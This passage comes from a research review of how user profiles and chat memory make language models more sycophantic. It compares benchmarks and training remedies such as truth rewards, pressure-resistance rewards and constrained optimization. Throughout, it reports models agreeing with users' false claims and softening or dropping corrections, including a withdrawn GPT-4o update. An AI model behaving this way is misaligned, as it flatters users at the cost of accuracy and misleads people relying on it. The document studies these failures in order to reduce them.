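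Adding a one-paragraph profile of the right persona directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% from those in the middle and 14.0% from open users. These rates average roughly 22%, so the profile increased inappropriate agreement by about a third.

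Some of the variation between models may come from their baseline rates, which ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, because the same influence adds fewer percentage points to a rare behaviour than to a common one. A model whose rate changes by only a few points can therefore still be noticeably sensitive to profiles, though the change in points is what matters to users.

In the control conditions, a profile of some other persona, in the same format, had very little effect, and a conversation of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) about mathematics, science and coding reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. The result therefore depends on how the profile fits the person and the claim, not just on extra text or the presence of a profile. For the cardiologist, a note about her specialty would be a risk when she asks about treatment A, but somebody else's note about gardening probably would not.

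When the model was given a long conversation with a persona but no profile, inappropriate agreement rose by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even if the conversation belonged to a different persona. Perhaps any sociable exchange makes a model a little more accommodating. The profile's effect also weakened when other text separated it from the message. With 32,000 tokens of technical conversation in between, the total increase was only 2.42 points, and with a matching personal conversation it was 3.53. A test that puts the profile right before the question may overstate the effect in long chats and better reflect the start of a new one.

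High stakes brought no extra caution. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.99 points on high-stakes claims and 6.94 on medium-stakes ones.

The experiment's main limits are that its personas are synthetic and its messages are designed to provoke agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it a stress test, not an estimate of how often deployed assistants fail. The 6.97-point figure also covers moral judgments and self-assessments as well as factual claims, so it doesn't measure the loss in factual correction alone.

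### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people's chat histories instead of invented personas. Thirty-eight US college students used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for about two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models these histories, either whole or condensed into a memory profile, and asked them for advice on ten personal conflicts.

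The ten conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and forum members had decided in every case that the poster had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change in percentage points for each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
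|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The increases for Gemini and Claude are far larger than any of SycoDrift's averages, and they come from a memory profile of a real person. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the full history did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the profile's contents. Two other results support this. How well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference to its agreement, and unrelated conversations also raised agreement for some models, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

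The advice questions are also less factual than the cardiologist's question. A forum's verdict is a rough standard of who was wrong, and a model that knows a user is anxious and overworked might reasonably judge her more kindly. The automatic judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300 answers, less often than SycoDrift's grader agreed with its experts. The researchers also had to discard 38% of the histories for Llama 4 Scout because the model responded to them with gibberish.

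In a second part of the experiment, the students rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. The history alone made no significant difference for either model tested. The match improved only when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly, and a very accurate guess improved it by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model apparently needs to know something about a person to slant an explanation towards her views, but not to agree with her conduct.

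### Questions of plain fact

A profile can also cause wrong answers when the user has made no false claim. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, put a stated preference in the prompt, such as a liking for concise answers, and asked multiple-choice questions with known answers. GPT-4.1 missed 5% of the questions it had answered correctly without the preference, GPT-4o-mini missed 11.5% and Mistral-7B missed 26%.

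These preferences concern only the form of the answer, so under truth invariance the losses should be zero. One way a preference for brevity can cause errors is by leaving a model less room to work through a problem in writing, and Okite and colleagues found cases where it cut off necessary steps. On short questions about common misconceptions, the pattern reversed, and requests for context or practical examples did more harm than requests for concision. The measure counts only losses and does not subtract questions that a model answered correctly only with the preference, so overall accuracy must fall by less than these rates suggest.

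Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied stored conversations instead of stated preferences. Their benchmark, PFQABench, gives each of 500 users a long chat history and two questions, one that needs the history and a factual one that the history cannot answer. To make the test hard, they chose factual questions that resemble topics in the user's history, so a model might mistake something the user once mentioned for the fact it needs.

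Across three models and four ways of supplying the history, accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. A steering method that suppresses the history's influence inside the model raised most of these scores to around 80%, which suggests the models usually had the knowledge. Accuracy fell as the researchers put more of the history in the prompt.

The prompts probably caused a good part of these losses. All four instructed the model to answer on the basis of the chat history or a summary of it. When the history doesn't contain the answer, a model that follows this instruction would fail even if it had no tendency to please the user. The results therefore reflect careless prompts and hard cases more than the accuracy typically lost when an assistant has a stored history.

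The same researchers simulated what might happen to people who learn from a personalized assistant. Two small language models acted as students and four larger ones as teachers. The students first attempted the factual questions alone, and the researchers kept 100 that the students could not answer. Each student then questioned a teacher until it reported that it understood, and took a final test. Students with a personalized teacher were 10.5% less accurate on average than students with a standard one.

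The comparison has a serious flaw: the standard teacher was told to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalized teacher was told to answer concisely from the chat history. Any student would probably learn more from the detailed explanations, whatever the teacher knew about her. The students were also simulated and the questions came from PFQABench, so the 10.5% cannot be used to predict the effect on human learners.

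### When a profile makes a model more critical

The main contrary evidence comes from Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models randomly generated user profiles, with details such as age, education and personality, without telling the models how to use them. A judge model then compared each personalized answer with a generic answer to the same prompt. If profiles had no effect, the judge would pick the personalized answer half the time.

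On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalized answers were more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more tentative in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8%. Information about the user seems to have made the models both gentler and more likely to challenge the user's framing. On another 250 questions, from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, the answers again became warmer, but the amount of blame they gave the user did not change consistently.

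In debates the effect went the other way. When a user said they strongly disagreed with the model's argument, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 72.6% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. An adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, which gives it grounds for disagreeing. For a peer, the same details make the relationship more prominent and disagreement harder. They suggest that models learn both patterns from human writing.

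Both halves of the result are weaker than they appear. The judge did not assess whether the challenged framings were wrong, so some of the additional challenges could be overcorrection. In the debates, the judge's instructions defined openness largely as hedging, asking questions and acknowledging the other side, all of which a model can do without changing its position.

A longer experiment directly measured whether a model changed its position. One copy of the model defended a view for ten rounds against another copy that kept disagreeing. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent did not significantly increase how often it switched sides. It switched more often only when the opponent filled its rebuttals with personal experiences and feelings. The same pattern held when a simulated user argued for an easy option against her own long-term goal.

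In Kelley and Riedl's study, the test closest to factual correction was only a control analysis. It used 999 multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, and in each the user said she strongly believed a wrong answer. Her stated belief reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 14 to 15 points without a user profile and 15 to 16 points with one. For most models, the profile made no significant difference to how often they accepted the wrong answer. For Mistral Small, it reduced acceptance on the law questions from 67.8% to 57.2%.

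### What could reconcile the findings

The clearest difference between the studies is whether the profile was related to the claim. Kelley and Riedl assigned profiles at random, so a user asking about law might have been an extraverted retiree or an anxious undergraduate. SycoDrift's mismatched profiles were similarly unrelated to the claim and also had little effect. Its matched profiles belonged to the persona for whom the false claim was written, and they raised inappropriate agreement in every model. On this reading, the two studies agree, and the danger comes from details about what the user believes or hopes about the question. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, also builds its factual errors around the user's profile. It includes a case the other tests lack, in which the user refers to a false memory and the assistant should say that it has no record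 of it.

Relevance does not explain everything, because random profiles also made models more tentative in debates. In the one model tested for it, a sentence or two of demographic details had this effect, while a neutral passage about Washington, DC did not. A plausible explanation is that almost any personal information softens a model's tone, but softer wording leads to a wrong answer only under further conditions. The law and philosophy questions allowed only a single-letter answer, which left no room for softening. In free text, a correction can become so gentle that the grader or the user no longer recognizes it as one. The warmth experiments also suggest that training can strengthen the link between softer tone and wrong answers, because the two increased together there.

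Instructions are another likely factor. The largest losses from prompts occurred when researchers told the model to personalize its answer or base it on the user's history. Kelley and Riedl gave no such instruction and found the smallest effects on substance. Instructions could also explain why the two studies that used the Reddit forum disagree. The model's role was to give advice in both, but memory profiles raised agreement by up to 45 points in one, while random profiles left blame unchanged in the other. The studies also used different models and measures, so instructions are only one possible explanation. A product that stores memories presumably tells its model to use them, so the study that found increased agreement would be more relevant to such products.

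A developer can't infer a new model's sensitivity from its general ability. The small effects for Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1 suggest that stronger models may lose less, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a capable model when Jain and colleagues tested it, had the largest increase.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate these explanations. It would give a model the same false claim while varying whether the user profile is matched or random, whether the model is instructed to personalize, and whether it acts as an adviser or a peer. It would need to score tone and correction separately, and include some users who are right, to detect overcorrection.

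## Does a separate reward for truthfulness work?

A personalized reward model gives the whole answer one score, so that score reflects a user's liking for agreement as well as her liking for brevity. One remedy is to score correctness separately and add that score to the reward. If a correction earns an extra point, the reward tilt toward agreement falls by one point, for example from +0.6 to −0.4. When the tilt is negative, training reduces inappropriate agreement, at least when optimization is weak. The difficulty is how to combine the two scores.

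### Training for truth and preference together

In TriAlign, Nguyen and colleagues train one model for everybody and describe the user in the prompt, so this is shared training for an assistant that relies on prompt personalization. The descriptions are personas from demographic groups, such as a 72-year-old widow who was once an executive at a law firm. For each training question, the researchers run eight copies of the model, called agents, each with a persona from a different group. Agent $i$ receives the reward

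$$r_i = t_i + \lambda_{\mathrm{pref}}\,p_i - \lambda_{\mathrm{cons}}\,\left|t_i - \bar{t}\,\right|$$

Here $t_i$ is 1 if the agent's final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $\bar{t}$ is the average of $t$ over all eight agents. The last term therefore penalizes an agent for being more or less accurate than the others. The preference score $p_i$ measures how well the answer fits six features of style, including complexity, structure and tone. GPT-4o predicted what each persona would prefer, so $p_i$ reflects predictions about types of people rather than real people's choices.

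Maximizing the average reward could still leave one group behind. The method therefore adds a term based on Nash social welfare, the product of everyone's returns. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, and the objective is the average of

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\Big(R_i + \lambda_{\mathrm{NSW}}\log(R_i+\epsilon)\Big)$$

where $R_i$ is the agent's discounted total reward over the conversation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The logarithm gives more credit for helping a group that is doing badly. Raising a return from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.69 to it, while raising one from 1.2 to 1.4 adds only 0.15.

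The agents answer each question up to four times. After each round, a language model compares the eight answers and writes each agent a note on how its answer differs from the rest. The correct answer is used only for the reward and isn't included in the instructions for this step, so if one agent is right and the other seven are wrong, that agent learns only that the others disagree.

The simulation produced 29,982 records. Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to reproduce the recorded answers, and give each one the weight

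$$w = e^{A/\beta}\,(Q+\epsilon)^{\lambda_{\mathrm{NSW}}/\beta}$$

$Q$ is the reward the agent collects from that round on, and $A$ is how many standard deviations $Q$ is above the eight agents' average. Since $A$ only compares the agents with one another, it averages zero whether all eight are right or all eight are wrong. The second factor differs between these two cases, because $Q$ is higher when all eight are right.

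The table shows results before and after training, with the user's preferences stated in the prompt. The gap is average accuracy minus the accuracy of the worst-served group.

| Test | Accuracy | Worst group | Gap (points) | Preference fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 32.8% → 46.7% | 26.7% → 43.3% | 6.1 → 3.3 | 69.1% → 69.9% |
| StereoSet | 31.7% → 78.8% | 21.7% → 77.3% | 10.0 → 1.5 | 74.4% → 79.1% |
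| MMLU-Pro | 75.2% → 83.1% | 67.1% → 75.7% | 8.1 → 7.4 | 69.1% → 69.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 73.0% → 85.3% | 72.1% → 84.5% | 1.1 → 0.8 | 69.1% → 75.5% |

Accuracy rose on all four tests without a loss in preference fit. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, stating the preferences in the prompt lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 32.8% before training. TriAlign recovered most of that loss, but the trained model still scored 4.4 points lower with the preferences in the prompt than without them (51.1%). Each group answered only about 30 questions, and the worst group's gain amounts to five more correct answers.

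TruthfulQA gives firmer evidence, with about 800 questions per group. It tests common misconceptions, so it is closer to factual correction, and none of its questions were in the training data. The large gain on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, is partly due to training on questions from the same source.

TriAlign's consistency result was weakest on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, where the gap between groups barely shrank. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best recorded answers reduced the gap to 3.3 points, but its worst group did slightly worse than TriAlign's (72.9% against 75.7%). TriAlign's gap therefore stayed large mostly because its other groups improved too.

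Both fairness terms seem to improve accuracy for the worst group. On StereoSet, that accuracy fell from 77.3% to 61.3% without the Nash term and to 68.4% without the consistency penalty. On MMLU-Pro, this time without stated preferences, it fell from 80.0% to 71.3% without the Nash term and to 74.3% without the consistency penalty. No run removed the truth reward itself, so its share of the improvement is unknown. A simpler baseline, which answers without the profile and then adapts the style, was slightly more accurate on AIME25 (48.2%) but fitted the preferences far less well (18.0%). The preference figures may also contain a copying error, since the untrained model scores exactly 69.1% on three different tests.

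All of this is indirect evidence about per-user preference optimization. Training covered 75 demographic groups, but testing covered only six, defined by gender and social class, and a language model wrote the personas. Every question had a known answer. No simulated user made a false claim or argued with the model, so the tests included nothing like the cardiologist's insistence on treatment A.

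### What a weighted sum allows

Nguyen and colleagues don't report the values of $\lambda_{\mathrm{pref}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{cons}}$ they used, although these determine whether a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. Suppose a wrong answer fits the user's preferences perfectly ($p = 1$) and the right one fits them poorly ($p = 0.2$). Ignoring the consistency penalty, the wrong answer scores $\lambda_{\mathrm{pref}}$ and the right one scores $1 + 0.2\,\lambda_{\mathrm{pref}}$. The wrong answer therefore scores higher when $\lambda_{\mathrm{pref}}$ exceeds $1/0.8$, or 1.25.

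With $\lambda_{\mathrm{pref}}$ below 1, the right answer would always get the higher reward, as long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1. But a small lead in reward changes behaviour only a little. Suppose the base policy gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the KL penalty has strength 1. The truth reward alone would lower that rate to 8%. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{pref}} = 1$, the right answer leads by only 0.2 points, and the rate falls only to 17%. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{pref}} = 2$, the rate rises to 31%.

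Errors by the truthfulness judge make the problem worse. If the judge is right 90% of the time about both correct and wrong answers, the average truth reward is only 0.8 points higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The limit on the preference weight then drops from 1.25 to 1.

A reward model fitted to one person's choices can give rewards outside the range 0 to 1. If the cardiologist picks the agreeing answer 19 times out of 20, that answer scores 2.9 points higher than the other, and a truth reward of one point outweighs her preference only if $\lambda_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is below 0.34. Another user's rewards may have a much smaller spread, so a single weight could protect one person but not the other. Rescaling everyone's rewards to between 0 and 1, as Poddar and colleagues did for other reasons, would at least give the weight the same meaning for all users.

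The consistency penalty can itself discourage correct answers. Suppose seven of the eight agents answer wrongly. If the eighth answers correctly, the mean truth score is 1/8 and, leaving preferences aside, its reward is $1 - \tfrac{7}{8}\lambda_{\mathrm{cons}}$. If it also answers wrongly, every agent matches the mean and its reward is 0. The correct answer therefore earns more only if $\lambda_{\mathrm{cons}}$ is below 8/7, or about 1.14. It also lowers the reward of each of the other seven agents by $\lambda_{\mathrm{cons}}/8$, so it raises the average reward of all eight only if $\lambda_{\mathrm{cons}}$ is below about 0.57.

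More generally, if $k$ of the other seven agents are right, answering correctly is worth

$$1 + \lambda_{\mathrm{cons}}\,\frac{2k-7}{8}$$

more than answering wrongly. The penalty supports the truth when most of the others are right and works against it when most are wrong, which should happen often on hard questions. Penalizing only the agents that fall below the mean would avoid this, because an agent could then never lose points for being right.

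OpenAI seems to have had a problem with reward weights in a GPT-4o update that it deployed and then withdrew in 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI wrote that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check (quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog). The ratings trained a model shared by all users, but a reward from one user's ratings would be added to the other rewards in the same way.

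### When the preference score rewards agreement

Lowering the preference weight is an inefficient fix if the preference score itself penalizes corrections. TriAlign's six features mostly concern presentation, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that broader preferences can easily turn into preferences about facts when they trained copies of a small shared model to emphasize or suppress 20 values likely to favour sycophancy. Their instructions for writing the grading rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

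Models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models trained to suppress one. The rate was 39.9% for the first group and 37.9% with a neutral rubric, so about two-thirds of the gap came from emphasizing the values and one-third from suppressing them. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

The experiment had no truth reward, so it doesn't show what happens when one is combined with the supportiveness rubric. But the rubric would penalize the same corrections that the truth reward encouraged, and at a high enough weight it would cancel the truth reward.

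This conflict could be hard to notice because true answers and supportive ones are mostly the same when users are right, so the two rewards would appear to agree on ordinary prompts. Developers can look for it by taking answers to a mistaken user and scoring each one with and without the correction, in the same tone. If adding the correction lowers the preference score, the score is measuring more than style. The same check would work on a reward model fitted to a single user.

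### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

A reward for correct answers doesn't directly teach a model what to do when a user pushes back. A reward for standing firm might, but it could also make the model ignore new evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that treats resisting pressure and following evidence as separate skills. They trained models for all users alike and did not test personalization.

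Let $\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q)$ be the model's distribution of answers to question $Q$ when the prompt contains pressure $P$ and evidence $C$, and let $C'$ be evidence for the opposite view. The two requirements are

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid \varnothing, C, Q), \qquad \pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid P, C', Q)$$

The first requirement is that user pressure alone should not change the model's answer. The second is that the answer should change with the evidence, even while the user applies pressure. A model that always repeats the same answer meets only the first requirement.

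The researchers built 800 groups of prompts covering mathematics, physics, political science and general matters of opinion. Each group has a question, an opinion, a passage of evidence for the opinion and a passage against it. A model first answered the question with each passage, without pressure from a user. In the training prompts, a user then presses the opinion as an ordinary person, an expert or a world authority such as a Nobel laureate. A second, smaller model judges whether the new answer implies or contradicts the one given without pressure on the same evidence. Most of the reward comes from these judgments. The table describes the reward's five parts and shows how removing each one affected Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the measures run from 0 to 1.

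| Part of the reward | What it favours | Main effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Not contradicting the unpressured answer | Drift under pressure rises from 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Context fidelity | Implying the unpressured answer | Match with that answer falls from 0.18 to 0.09 |
| Position consistency | Adopting the evidence's position when it contradicts the user | Difference between answers to opposite evidence falls from 0.42 to 0.24 |
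| Agreement penalty | Avoiding hedges and the user's opinion | Hedging and agreement rise from 0 to 0.29 |
| Factual correctness | Implying the unpressured answer, in mathematics and physics only | Match with that answer falls from 0.18 to 0.15 |

Removing a part mainly worsened the measure most closely related to it, which suggests that the parts do different jobs. The evidence is somewhat circular, because the measures use the same automatic judgments as the reward. The context-fidelity measure is also hard to interpret, because the paper's main text treats a high score as good, while an appendix treats it as a sign that the model ignores the evidence.

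"Factual correctness" is a misleading name for the fifth part, which has the same formula as context fidelity. Both compare the answer with what a model said without pressure, and neither uses an answer key. In physics, the two passages support contradictory positions, so at least one must be wrong, yet an answer earns more reward for taking whichever position the passage in the prompt supports. An assistant trained this way might resist the cardiologist's authority but still give in if she pasted a misleading article into the chat.

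The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so a correct answer that agrees with her loses points. This could lead to overcorrection, but the results show no sign of it. When pressure and evidence pointed the same way on factual questions, Llama 3.1 kept its position 97.9% of the time before training and 98.4% after. Shapira and colleagues derive a smaller agreement penalty, which they treat as a constraint on training.

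Across seven models, the share of answers in which the model kept its position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinions. The scores were already so high that these tests left little room for improvement. In SycophancyEval, a harder test, users suggest a wrong answer, and the training included no prompts of this kind. Sycophancy fell by about 16 percentage points in each of the five models tested. Llama 3.1 still went along with the user 55.0% of the time, down from 71.5%.

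The training helped against only some kinds of pressure. Llama 3.1 did no better than before when users described years of personal effort behind an opinion. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, training reduced excessive validation and indirectness by 11 to 18 points but did not make models more likely to challenge a user's framing or moral position. This is a serious gap because factual correction often means challenging a premise.

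Mohsin and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model wrote four answers to each prompt and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. In an early version of the training, the model drifted towards short, hedged answers of fewer than 60 tokens. These all scored about the same, so learning stopped. The researchers fixed this by giving no reward to answers under 60 words, strengthening the KL penalty and first fine-tuning the model on unpressured answers. Llama 3.1's answers then averaged about 271 tokens.

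The minimum length would be awkward in a personalized assistant because some users want short answers. "No, the evidence favours B" is a complete correction in five words, but it would earn no reward under this rule. A developer would need another way to tell a brief correction from an evasive answer.

### Questions without an answer key

Unlike competition mathematics problems, most questions people ask an assistant have no answer key. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a reward that doesn't need one. The reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted.

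Here the respondents are 64 responses that the model writes to a single prompt, in which a user voices an opinion on a true-or-false question. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward for response $i$, if its answer is $k$, is

$$r_i = \log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_{ij}}{\bar{x}_j}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of responses that gave answer $j$, $y_{ij}$ is the share that response $i$ predicted, and $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of all the predictions. The first term rewards surprisingly common answers, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

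Suppose the user says a claim is true. All 64 responses predict that 60% of them will agree with her, but only 45% do. On the first term, a response that agrees then earns $\log(0.45/0.60)$, or −0.29, and one that disagrees earns $\log(0.55/0.40)$, or +0.32. If the responses had predicted 45% agreement and 60% had agreed, the signs would flip and training would strengthen agreement. The method therefore works only once the predictions are roughly accurate, and the second term is meant to make them accurate.

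The main theorem treats each response as a respondent with an honest opinion who sometimes reports the user's view instead. Given suitable predictions and a large enough group, copying the user earns a lower reward on average than reporting the honest opinion, but the proof doesn't guarantee this for a group of 64. Mytsyk and colleagues say the theorem doesn't prove that training reduces sycophancy. It compares rewards while holding the other respondents' behaviour fixed, whereas training changes all the responses together. The result is also an average over many questions, so sycophancy may still earn a higher reward on a particular question.

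A further theorem shows that using a common rule for answering can't raise the first term, which rules out some forms of collusion. However, a group in which everyone reports the opposite of their opinion earns as much as an honest one. If every response agrees with the user and predicts with certainty that the others will too, all the rewards are zero and training can't move the model away from that answer.

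The theorem also doesn't guarantee correctness. In the theorem's model, an honest opinion is whatever belief earlier training produced, and the reward preserves that belief even if it is wrong. The study did not test per-user preference optimization, but if an adapter trained on the cardiologist's choices had changed the assistant's own view of treatment A, the Bayesian Truth Serum would preserve the changed view.

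Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train five small models, without personalizing them to individual users. The best result came from SmolLM3-3B. On 100 test questions, the user's opinion changed its answer 23% of the time before training and 4% after, and its accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. A plain reward for correct answers reduced these changes about as much and raised accuracy to 97%, so the Bayesian Truth Serum has no clear advantage when an answer key exists. The method also used about 80 times as much computation as fine-tuning on labelled examples.

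Of the other models, only Phi-3 showed a significant reduction on this test, and only under one of the two prompts. The researchers also used the correct answers to choose which version of Phi-3 to keep. Three of the five models showed no significant change. In conversations of several turns, all five resisted pressure for longer, but the increase was significant for only three.

Some of the results also don't fit the theory. Rewarding only accurate predictions still cut SmolLM3's answer changes by 14 points, even though the predictions don't depend on the answer. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer to almost everything. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so a developer who measured only answer changes could miss that it is useless. A related rule that requires no predictions but gives rarer answers a higher reward worked nearly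 as well as the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this higher reward for rare answers is what reduces sycophancy.

A developer who can check only a few facts could instead use those checks to decide how far to trust each source of feedback. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can recover the right objective even when most evaluators favour wrong answers, as long as the truthful ones do better on the checks. The method gives each evaluator a weight, which shrinks relative to the others with each error, and the weights always add up to one. In per-user training the user is the only evaluator, so her weight stays at one however many checks she fails. The method could help there only if the developer added other people's judgments on questions of fact.

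### Sycophancy scores in a deployed model

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI trained its next model directly against sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, then used the score as a reward. The training was the same for all users. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

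These reductions are large, and real traffic is a better guide to everyday use than invented prompts. But the sycophancy reward's own contribution is unknown, because OpenAI compared whole models and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. For example, the fast model also made factual errors in 26% fewer of its claims. The score also doesn't measure whether the model became more likely to reject valid corrections. Testing whether the reward still works under prompt personalization would require comparing users who have memory turned on with users who don't, but OpenAI's published figures separate only free users from paying ones.

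## Can correction be enforced as a constraint?

A penalty of fixed size can be outbid, just as a fixed reward for truthfulness can. If a developer subtracts one point from any answer that agrees with a false claim, this cancels a one-point preference for agreement. Against the 2.9-point gap of a user who nearly always picks the agreeing answer, it leaves 1.9 points in place, and at $\beta = 1$ agreement rises from 20% to 64%. (Here $\beta$ is again the strength of optimization, so a larger value means a weaker KL penalty.)

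With a constraint, the developer sets the outcome instead of the penalty. She might require that the assistant agree with false claims at most 20% of the time, and let the penalty grow until the assistant meets that limit. For the user with a 2.9-point gap, the penalty grows to 2.9.

### Distance and direction

Preference training already includes one restraint, the KL penalty, but as Mohsin and colleagues point out, it limits only how far the model moves, not in which direction. In the cardiologist's case, a KL divergence of 0.05 from the base policy is enough to lower agreement from 20% to about 8% or raise it to about a third, depending on the reward.

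A strong enough KL penalty would keep the agreement rate close to 20%, but it would also keep all other behavior close to where it started. To stop a one-point preference for agreement from pushing the rate above 22%, the developer would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.12. Technical wording that starts at 20% and has the same one-point advantage would then also reach only 22%, so there would be hardly any personalization.

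The KL penalty gives even less protection when developers train in rounds and use each new model as the reference for the next round. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), the penalty then "slows but does not prevent" drift. With a one-point reward for agreement and $\beta = 1$, the rate of agreement rises from 20% to 40% in the first round, 65% in the second and 83% in the third. An assistant retrained on each month's feedback would drift this way unless its developers kept the original base policy as the reference.

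A model that already tends to correct people may also shift more slowly toward agreeing with them. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, without personalizing it to individual users. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The paper attributes the slow rise in training loss to this habit. The slow rise is weak evidence for that explanation, because the loss in this kind of training starts near zero whatever the model's habits are.

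### A penalty that adjusts itself

A developer can limit agreement directly by maximizing the reward while requiring the rate of agreement to stay within a set limit. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the size of the penalty on the unwanted behaviour. Training alternates between two steps. First the model adapts to the current penalty. Then the training program raises $\lambda$ if the rate of agreement is above the limit, or lowers it, though never below zero, if the rate is below the limit. If the process settles, either $\lambda$ is zero because the model meets the limit without a penalty, or the rate equals the limit. For the cardiologist with a one-point gap, agreement is 40% when $\lambda$ is 0, 29% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1, so a 20% limit leads to a $\lambda$ of 1.

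In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models to limit harmful answers. They asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings show only which of two answers is worse, but a limit needs a fixed threshold, so the crowdworkers also labelled each answer safe or harmful. The researchers used these labels to train the cost model to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below. A constraint on truth would need the same kind of label, because the more accurate of two answers may still be wrong.

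Over three rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because the researchers also added new adversarial prompts between rounds. A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would lead to the same best policy, but using the multiplier means the developer doesn't have to guess that value.

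In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) find the multiplier $\lambda$ without retraining the language model. The base model drafts several answers to a small set of calibration prompts, and a reward model and a cost model score them. They then use these scores to estimate the average cost for any $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ never increases that cost, so a binary search finds the value that just meets the limit. They call this value a shadow price, the amount of reward given up for a slightly tighter limit. When a user asks a question, the system uses best-of-$N$ to pick the answer with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

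On two models of about 3 billion parameters, values of $\lambda$ below the calibrated one broke the limit, and values above it reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF, which does retrain the model, still had the best trade-off overall. Two public scoring models rated the answers much less harmful with the calibrated $\lambda$ than with none, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly differed. Chittepu and colleagues think that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73. Alternatively, the penalty may have improved the scores more than the answers.

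Both studies constrained harmfulness, not truthfulness, and neither personalized its model. Truthfulness is probably harder to constrain, because a grader can often recognize a dangerous answer from the text alone but needs to know some cardiology to recognize that recommending A is wrong.

### Agreeing no more often than the base policy

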